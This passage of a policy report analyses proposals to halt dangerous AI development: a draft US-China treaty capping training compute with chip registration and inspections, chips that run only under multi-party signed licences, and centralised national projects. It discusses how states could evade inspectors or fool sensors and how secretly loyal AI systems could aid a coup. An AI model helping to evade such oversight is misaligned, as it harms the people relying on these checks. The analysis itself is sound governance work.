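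Enforcing a limit on operations requires knowing where the chips are. Article V would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could be monitored where they were. Smaller clusters might have to be moved into shared facilities, but their owners could keep using them remotely. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

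The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits, assuming the chips run at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision format. The last column gives the registration schedule that Scher and colleagues expect.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
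| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft excludes clusters of fewer than 16 chips because a cluster of 16 would need two years to break the upper limit. However, the registration schedule conflicts with the treaty's own deadline, because governments can't list every covered cluster within 120 days if the smallest take until the second year to register.

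The top of the table shows how little warning the world might get. At the same speed, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could reach the upper limit in about ten minutes, if the company could put every chip on one run. A government that expelled the inspectors could do the same with the data centres on its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but it would also end the safe uses of existing AI, and they judge that monitoring is good enough to make the destruction unnecessary.

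Satellites and electricity records can reveal data centres with more than about 10,000 chips. For smaller ones, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews and informers. Smuggled chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000, gathered in one place, could exceed the upper limit in three hours, so a register that relied on owners to come forward would not be enough.

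New chips would be easier to track because so few companies supply them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. Under Article VI, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Members could generally buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. China's growing chip industry will make these controls harder to maintain.

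Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, could not easily join a treaty led by China. The proposed solution is modeled on nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a separate arrangement that includes the United States.

### Why existing models could keep running

The agreement restrains training far more than use because training needs far more hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training therefore happens in a few conspicuous places, while a finished model could run in a back room.

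Governments also can't reliably undo training by ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model, so the safest time to stop one is before anyone has trained it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a suspicious foreign government.

Letting existing models run also gives countries a reason to join, since members would keep their chips and the services that depend on them. Under Article VII, inspectors would check that declared data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They could also require slower cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. If the agency still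 couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

This part of the design depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that it wasn't obvious existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement looks out of date, given METR's finding in November 2026 about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Barnett counts any model that can substantially help to build a dangerous successor as dangerous itself. Containing such models would mean monitoring what they do, even on small clusters, and he warns that this may be too difficult. Negotiators today would first have to decide whether the best current models already count as dangerous by this definition.

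Because the agreement lets existing models keep running, it also has the same weakness as any freeze on training. A company's leaders, or a head of state with loyal AI systems already in the ministries, could keep using the systems they had.

### Limits on research

A fixed limit on operations also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report the run. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the time to less than 14 months.

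Article VIII therefore restricts research on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. The agency would classify each restricted topic as controlled, meaning that governments monitor the work, or prohibited. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

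To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A country that assembled a secret team from that group might struggle to hide their absence. But the draft lets a researcher's home government supervise the interview, and a researcher is unlikely to report a secret state programme in front of an official from that state.

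These limits would also face a legal challenge in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private work. The courts have never settled whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question. A ban on publishing methods that thousands of people already know would be harder to defend than a ban on publishing bomb designs.

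### Which checks exist and which are prototypes

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the components of a halt by how ready they were in July 2025. The table shows some of the grades.

| Readiness | Components |
|---|---|
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; spying; whistleblower channels; tracking key researchers |
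| Medium: needs significant work | Concentrating chips in declared data centres; inspecting chip factories; defining prohibited research |
| Low: no working prototype | Chips that report their own location; monitoring through features built into chips; monitoring by software; automated auditors |

The methods that were ready mostly rely on people and paperwork, while those that would reveal what a chip is doing mostly were not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar conclusion after a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. They divide the problem into four claims that an inspector must confirm:

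- The declared work is what the chips actually did.
- That work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Someone who wants to cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle confirm all four claims. One uses security features inside the chips. Two more use devices added from outside, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

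The methods that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation, but their reliability depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The three technical layers could probably be defeated until researchers make substantial progress. Some parts already exist. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their data to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break current versions.

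Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre monitoring as ready, including the use of outside measurements to classify what chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues find unsolved problems in that kind of measurement. The more cautious view seems right for a treaty between rivals, because a state trying to cheat would design its workload to fool the sensors.

Scale is a further problem, because Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. By the draft agreement's figures, two thousand H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in two months, ten times the treaty's upper limit. Inspectors might therefore miss a run that broke the agreement even if all the technical problems Baker and colleagues list were solved. Negotiators could raise the limit to match what inspectors can detect, but they would lose the margin that Scher and colleagues wanted.

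### Inspections and responses to violations

Under Article X, a country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site the other country had not declared. Once the agreement's governing council approved the request, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 inspections of this kind a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

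If a country violated the agreement, the council could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not seek territory or a change of government. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

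Article XII would let a member act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. This makes the threat of action more believable when time is short, but it also gives a powerful state a pretext. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could bomb a data centre before the council had examined the evidence, and condemning the attack afterwards would not undo the damage.

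Countries could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling their covered chips and chipmaking equipment. They would remain subject to Protective Actions if they then tried to build superintelligence.

### Who would control the agreement

The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy, appoint the head of the technical agency and approve challenge inspections. Both members would have to agree to these decisions, and either could veto a decision by the agency. In an emergency the agency's head could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

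Requiring the United States and China to agree on changes protects each from the other, since neither could loosen the rules for itself or permanently tighten them for its rival. A US president would need China's consent to restart a favoured American project, and a Chinese leader would likewise need US consent to restart a Chinese one. Few of the domestic proposals have a check as independent as this.

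Because the council must approve every challenge inspection unanimously, the United States could block a visit to an American site and China could block one to a Chinese site. The council apparently also could not find that either country had broken the agreement without that country's own vote. No other country would have this protection. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. Because the council in this agreement would have only two members, the simplest fix would be to bar a country from voting on inspections of its own territory.

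The power to restart work is even more concentrated. A run that broke the limits could resume only with the agency's approval, which either leading country could veto. Read literally, the draft would also let each of these countries veto an order to pause one of its own runs. Ending the halt altogether would take an amendment, which needs only the council's agreement. The other members could make recommendations but not vote.

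Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. They add that world leaders may also want to require progress on concentrated power. The draft's articles include none of these conditions, so the American and Chinese leaders could end the halt whenever it suited them both. They could also keep it in place for everyone else and approve exceptions for their own projects. The draft therefore wouldn't prevent the two leaders from working together to gain power, though it would restrain one acting alone.

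The council can admit more members, and Scher and colleagues leave its final membership to negotiation. They kept it small so it could act quickly. A larger council could preserve most of that speed if the two leading countries could still tighten the rules alone but needed a broad majority to relax them.

### Military data centres

The draft's limits on training apply to military sites too, but Article VII lets the agency rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive facilities and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might see this as unfair, but think armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise resist the agreement.

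This concession weakens the agreement in the places where an executive coup would be most likely to use AI. A head of state could move AI work into a military data centre and cite national security to limit inspectors' access. The automated monitoring that would replace inspectors is also the least developed part of the system. Barnett expects some states to keep military chips out of any tracking scheme and to refuse access to classified research. Those states would then be unable to prove that they were complying, even if they were.

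As a partial solution, governments could declare the number of chips at each military site and let inspectors measure the site's electricity supply from outside the fence. This would reveal little about the work inside, but it would put an upper bound on how much training the site could do.

### Secret programmes, refusal and surveillance

The most obvious danger is a secret programme. Scher and colleagues argue that a large one would need chips, electricity, construction workers and well-known researchers, any of which intelligence agencies might notice. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and their families and offer them asylum. These arguments are convincing for a programme with tens of thousands of chips, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small team working on a new method with ordinary hardware would leave far fewer traces.

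The proposal cites arms control to show that rivals can accept intrusive checks. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. They exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left.

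START I shows that governments can open secret sites to an enemy when both gain from it. But its inspectors mainly counted and measured large objects such as missiles, while the work a data centre does may change from one day to the next. The IAEA is a better comparison. It uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that nuclear facilities with peaceful uses keep to them. Scher and colleagues warn that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they would work for AI.

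Some countries might refuse to join. The draft would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could also impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force. Economic pressure has failed before: North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The threat of force would be credible against a small state with one large data centre, but much less so against a country with nuclear weapons. Barnett thinks a few holdouts might be manageable, provided they didn't have enough untracked hardware for a large training run.

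The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. Governments would gain lists of AI researchers and the authority to track their employment, interview them, and punish unauthorised research. An authoritarian government could use these powers against scientists it already distrusted. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could help such governments, but they believe the current path is worse. They argue that if a company builds superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world.

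Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because the surveillance would begin immediately. They propose to limit the risk by defining the powers narrowly, requiring transparency and involving several countries. Baker and colleagues add practical protections, such as tests that report only whether a model passed and a requirement that several parties approve any use of a monitoring device to shut chips down. Neither of these would do much to protect a researcher questioned by their own government.

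### How far the United States and China have got

When Scher and colleagues published the draft, they wrote that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. They therefore described a gradual route to the agreement:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and both countries begin to track chips and share limited information.
2. Officials set up secure channels of communication. Each country confidentially describes its most important AI systems and data centres every year, and gives notice of large training runs.
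3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Some groundwork exists for the early stages. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, and they have since set up the hotline for AI incidents. The hotline is the easiest part of the second stage, because it lets officials explain an accident without revealing anything in advance. The reactions of Trump and Chinese state media to Amodei's call for pacing suggest that neither side is close to discussing limits.

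A sensible next step would be for the two countries to exchange the locations of their largest data centres. Satellites can already find most of them, so each country would reveal little, and each could learn whether the other had reported its sites honestly before having to rely on such a list.

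## Chips that run only while several parties consent

MIRI's draft treaty would require American and Chinese consent to restart a large training run, but it would rely on inspectors for enforcement, and a government that expelled them could break the limits within minutes. An alternative is to build this requirement into the chips. Each chip would need regular permission to keep running, so a halt would begin when the people holding the keys stopped giving it.

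Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, outlined such a design in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He would first try making people legally liable for harm their AI causes, and would turn to hardware if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary. The aim would be to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies all signed a permission once a week. Buterin doesn't name the bodies, but says at least one would have no military ties.

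Even a 90% cut in compute might leave a lot of it in one place. It would be hard to train a frontier model on the remaining tenth if it were scattered across small machines. But if it were all in one owner's data centres, that owner would have no rivals and roughly the same share of the world's pre-cut AI compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### How a chip checks its permission

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how an expiring permission could work:

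1. The chip generates a long random number, and its owner sends the number to the authorising body.
2. The body signs the number with a private key, a secret code that only it holds. The result is a licence.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key in its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so taking the chip apart doesn't help a forger.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
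5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless somebody acts. An ordinary off signal might never reach a chip hidden in a shielded room with no internet connection.

A chip could check for several signatures in the same way. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys, mainly to protect against theft. Petrie leaves wider schemes for shared consent to future work.

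### All chips or none

In Petrie's design, each licence is tied to a random number generated by a particular chip, so whoever signs the licences can renew those for one company's chips and let another's expire. This would help against a single reckless developer, but it would also let a head of state shut down every developer except an ally.

The signatures in Buterin's proposal would be the same for every device, so the holders could not halt everyone except one favoured company. Any chip could use the signatures they issued, and refusing to sign would stop the favoured company's chips along with the rest.

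The holders could still cheat by signing in secret and giving the signatures only to their favourite, which would have good reason not to share them. To make this harder, Buterin suggests an optional feature: the chip could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A design meant to prevent favouritism should make this feature compulsory.

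Shared signatures also need a different way to expire, since they can't be tied to each chip's own random number. The chip could contain a trusted clock, or it could count the weekly signatures and reject any it had already used. With only a counter, an owner could keep some chips idle, save their unused signatures and use them during a halt.

Buterin wants an all-or-nothing design mainly because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. A government could exempt its military from a legal order by adding one clause, but exempting it from this system would require a supply of chips without the lock, which random inspections might find.

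This design would also stop internal use, which most of the laws and bills regulate poorly or not at all. A chip without permission can't train a model, serve customers or run an unreleased model for a chief executive. It also can't run a secretly loyal system inside a ministry, if that system depends on covered hardware.

### Three signatures or two

Buterin's rule requires all three holders to agree before AI work can continue. Requiring only two would produce very different results. Suppose that in a crisis each holder has a 10% chance of making the wrong decision, through error, bribery or pressure, and that their mistakes are independent. Either rule could then fail through a wrongful halt, which stops the chips when they should keep running, or a blocked halt, which leaves them running when they should stop.

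Suppose each of three holders independently makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. If all three must sign for the chips to run, one wrongful refusal stops them, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A needed halt is blocked only if all three wrongly sign, which has a chance of 0.1³, or 0.1%. If two signatures are enough, either mistake requires at least two holders to be wrong, and the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

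| | One holder | All three must sign | Two of three must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrongful halt | 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Chance of a blocked halt | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| What someone who captures one holder can do alone | Halt the chips or keep them running | Halt the chips | Neither |
| What someone who captures two holders can do | Not applicable | Halt the chips | Halt the chips or keep them running |

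Weekly renewal makes wrongful halts more likely, because every week brings another chance of a lost key or a dispute. If each holder had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one unwanted halt in a year would be about 79% under the three-signature rule and about 1.5% under the two-signature rule.

The two-signature rule looks better on these numbers, but they are valid only if the holders are independent. A government that could pressure two of them would have complete control under that rule, whereas under Buterin's rule the third could still stop the chips. His rule is therefore the stronger check on someone who wants AI work to continue. Its weakness is that any one holder could demand a favour in return for signing. The all-or-nothing design limits this threat because a government that refused to sign would lose its own AI too. The threat would work better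 for a government that had little AI to lose or had stockpiled chips without the lock.

A time limit could combine the two rules. Chips would normally need three signatures, but after a halt had lasted 30 days they would accept two. Any one holder could stop dangerous work immediately but would need an ally to extend the halt past 30 days. The designers would have to prevent a holder from restarting the 30 days by signing for a week and then refusing again.

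### The Compute Pause Button

Expiring licences are one part of a larger plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues called the Compute Pause Button. The plan would restrict compute through three kinds of measures, and they say it needs all three to work. Technical measures would apply to the chip itself. Traceability measures would track chipmaking equipment, factories, finished chips and the customers who rent them. Regulatory measures would consist of export controls and limits on production. For the production limits, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite US quotas on controlled drugs, which officials base on expected legitimate demand.

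The table shows their assessment of the technical measures in 2025. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip.

| Measure | What it would do | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks its work against agreed rules | Several years of research | Nobody can deploy it yet |
| Caps on operations | The chip stops when a training run reaches a limit | Several years of research | A developer could split the run into smaller ones |
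| Offline licensing | The chip needs new permission once it has used its allowance | Within a year, using firmware | Skilled owners could tamper with the firmware |
| Fixed sets | Only a limited number of chips can work together | Under a year | Developers can spread training across clusters |
| Model locking | A new model's weights stay encrypted until an outside body approves their release | One to five years | The original developer can still use the model |

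Fixed sets of chips may already be losing their value. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between chips. Model locking has the same weakness as a halt to public access, which is that the developer keeps the model.

Offline licensing comes closest to Buterin's proposal, but Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, issue the licences. It could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country or belonged to a banned company. *Building the Pause Button*, from the campaign group PauseAI, similarly recommends that one authority issue all licences and manage the keys. A single authority would be simpler to run and could spare companies that had done nothing wrong, but anyone who captured it could choose which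 companies survived.

PauseAI also points out that the chipmaking machines ASML sells have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The switches could stop factories from making more chips, but chips already in data centres would keep running.

### Off-switches held by many states

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would divide the power to halt AI among many governments. An international body would gather most frontier compute at a few monitored sites and could punish violations by cutting a member's access to models, then to compute. The member states would hold a separate off-switch that about 30% of them could trigger together, though the proposal leaves the exact share open, and it could exceed half.

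The states could stop the international body itself if someone captured it, because their switch doesn't depend on that body. A minority can trigger the switch, so a majority couldn't protect a dangerous project from being halted.

With ten members, three could order a halt. If each member had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrongful halt would be about 7%, and the chance of a needed halt being blocked would be less than one in a million. But governments don't vote independently. A large power with two loyal allies could order a halt at will and use it against a rival, because these switches could disable one country's chips and leave others running.

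As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a data centre, which is why the proposal puts the sites far from cities. Like the military strikes that MIRI's draft treaty allows, this option could give an aggressive government a pretext. It is also a poor safeguard against a power-seeking leader, because it would work only if another country were willing to risk a war.

The plan also assumes that governments should hold the votes. Each state's vote would probably belong to its executive, so a president planning to seize power at home would control one. Other leaders might stop that president, but not if they hoped to do the same. Reserving some votes for courts or legislatures would help, as would Buterin's requirement for a holder with no military ties.

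### How much warning the holders need

Holders also need a way to decide when to withhold permission. A proposal from September 2026 borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones. Under the proposal, a system counts as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks.

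The permitted level would therefore have to be well below the dangerous one. The proposal recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that even if the estimate were badly wrong, governments would probably still have a year to react. The margin has to be larger than for uranium because a better model can speed up work on its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich.

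Officials could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or allowing each developer fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, officials would have to tighten one of these limits. According to the proposal, governments may already need to destroy the weights of GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Destroying those models might not be enough. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the closed ones. Going back to the level of the open models would therefore give a breakout time of only about 18 to 32 months, and governments can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A breakout time of three years would also require strict limits on chips.

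Breakout time works well with Buterin's chips because they would stop within about a week of the last signature, leaving nearly all of the warning period for detecting a problem and agreeing on what to do. But estimates of breakout time would rest on expert judgement, and a biased authority could order a rival's best model destroyed. Temporary suspension would be a better remedy, because a signer who turned out to be wrong could reverse it. Breakout time also doesn't account for what people could do with permitted models, and a leader whose existing AI systems were good enough for a coup would have a breakout time of zero.

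### What chips can do and what remains research

Existing products already use the basic components. The American think tank CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones use hardware to block unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether someone has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel sells server processors with features that it can activate later through firmware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a precedent for licensing.

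An AI off-switch is hard to secure because the chip's owner may be the attacker. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in every chip, with each circuit controlling an essential function such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but chip designers would need years to produce the new hardware.

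Proving what a chip has been doing is harder still. Ammann and Dalrymple write in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that developers can't prove how they trained a model without giving outsiders full access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would let developers prove such claims without revealing trade secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could confirm how many are working together and, if regulators required it, limit the number. A simple off-switch doesn't need these mechanisms because it stops all work on the chip, whether or not that work is permitted.

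### The chips already in use

A lock in new chips doesn't affect old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the lock, unlocked chips would make up 10% of the total after about 33 months and 1% after about five and a half years. Buterin's 90–99% cut would therefore become possible only some years after the first locked chips went on sale. A rule that slowed chip production in the meantime would delay it further.

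Firmware could cover some existing chips sooner. It would work best on companies that generally obey the law, since an owner with enough skill and money could remove it. A chief executive planning a coup might have both, and a government certainly could. Buterin accepts that any hardware limit is temporary, because work that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop in five years.

### Hospitals and other users

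The same chips run hospital software, scientific research and ordinary business services. An all-or-nothing halt would stop these too, and a wrongful one could cause deaths. Those who hold the switch might therefore hesitate to use it even when a halt is justified.

Exempting essential users would require someone to decide who was essential. A president could classify the armed forces as essential, and a developer could move its research into a hospital's data centre to qualify.

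Slowing every chip would be a better compromise than exempting some users. Each chip could keep 5% of its normal capacity without permission, which would cut total capacity by 95%, within Buterin's range. Hospitals could use the remaining capacity for urgent work, and no official would have to choose between users. But the largest owners would keep the most capacity, and 5% of a leading developer's capacity would be enough to run existing models for a small group of insiders. A halt aimed at developers' internal use would have to allow much less than 5%, and hospitals would need backup systems that didn't depend on the chips.

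### An off-switch as a target

An attacker could steal enough signing keys to keep any chip running, or destroy enough to disable chips permanently. Under Buterin's rule, a thief would need keys from all three holders, but a saboteur could disable the chips by destroying one holder's key and its backups. Under the two-signature rule, chips could still run after the loss of one key.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't compromise all the chips. Separate keys would conflict with Buterin's all-or-nothing design, because the key holders could sign for a favoured company's batches and refuse the others. An all-or-nothing switch needs common keys, which makes each key more valuable to an attacker.

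Cutting the communication link is a simpler attack. Petrie would make licences last for days, to allow time for repairs, and would let people deliver them by satellite or on a storage device. His design also requires each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which might worry the operators of a military data centre with no internet connection. With Buterin's shared signatures, the same message could go to every site and the chips wouldn't need to send anything back.

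Countries would also have to trust that the chip's designers hadn't added a secret switch of their own. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. China would have good reason to insist on both before depending on American chips, as would any other country that agreed to let foreigners hold a key.

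## Restraint through a single project or a dominant state

MIRI's draft treaty and Buterin's chips both require rival governments to share control of a halt. If those governments refuse, somebody else has to enforce it. Governments could merge frontier developers into a single project, so that stopping AI meant stopping one organisation. Or one state or a group of allies could become strong enough to make everyone else stop. Both approaches would make a halt easier to enforce, but only by giving more power to whoever ran the project or led the coalition.

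### A regulator that controls no AI

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why efforts to slow AI tend towards these arrangements. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He warns about concentrated power even though he favours serious efforts to slow development and his main fear is that people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

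Carlsmith's argument starts within a single country, where a government can allow or block AI development without controlling any AI. A company that wanted to take a dangerous step would submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the step was safe enough, and an agency would approve or reject it. Carlsmith compares this to the FAA, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. The agency would see trade secrets but wouldn't share them, so the companies could stay separate and keep competing.

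Carlsmith accepts that the power to halt or permit a technology can be worrying in itself, but notes that governments already hold it over many technologies. The June export order suggests that he is a little too relaxed about this. Commerce had no frontier model when it acted, yet the government obtained early access to Anthropic's future models and some of the company's compute for testing. A law meant to keep the regulator out of AI development should therefore forbid it from bargaining for access.

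### Why rivals can't share that regulator

No neutral third party exists to do the same job between countries. An American developer that wanted to resume work during an international halt would have to describe its training methods to an international body as part of its safety case. If some of that body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the US government would assume that the methods had leaked. China would have the same worry about its own developers.

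A leak would also shorten the halt, because hidden projects could use the better methods on any unmonitored chips. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent pace of improvement in training methods, a hidden project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since fewer people and chips would be devoted to it, but AI researchers could speed it up again.

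The rivals could share their secrets freely, but the leading country would then give up its advantage in algorithms. They could instead stop without any procedure for restarting. Carlsmith considers the lack of a procedure a serious flaw, partly because he doubts that a halt could last for decades and wants researchers to use the time to learn how to make AI safe. He also mentions verification by AI and more neutral evaluators as possibilities, but doesn't claim that anyone has worked out how to use them.

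MIRI's draft would have this problem because developers would have to hand over their training code. Governments might tolerate that for runs far below the frontier, but restarting frontier work would expose the methods they most want to protect.

Countries that had already pooled their secrets would have less reason to keep separate projects. A country that refused to pool them could still impose restraint on its rivals while judging its own work. Carlsmith therefore sees momentum towards either a merged project or enforcement by a dominant power. He would also want a new decision at every level of capability, rather than one long pause. Whoever made those decisions would then keep that power for as long as development continued.

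### One national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The commission wanted to win a race, but a government could use the same kind of project to slow AI development.

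*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under the US government's direct control and suggests that the Defense Production Act might authorize its creation. The act is better suited to taking over AI development than to halting it, since it doesn't let a president forbid training.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers a best guess that merging Western AGI projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this judgment is.

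A merger has some advantages. Western companies would no longer race one another, although teams within the project might. Pooling their chips could lengthen America's lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about three and a half times OpenAI's compute. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend, and the government could protect it against theft.

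But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A large project might also be slower and less inventive than several competing companies. And although such a project would be easy to stop, a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

The loss of competitors would also remove people with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so its staff and the government could have abilities that nobody else could buy. Because the project would work closely with the president, it would be less able to check the presidency.

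Forethought suggests limiting the project to pretraining and safety tests. Several private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could also stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. However, a powerful project might ignore these rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

The other option is to keep the companies separate and require each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, the government could make the leader offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods.

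Forethought prefers several projects partly because of two judgements that others may not share. It thought governments could probably regulate competition between Western companies, but two years later Congress had passed none of the bills that would let an official stop a frontier developer. It also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put that risk at 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a project that could stop immediately.

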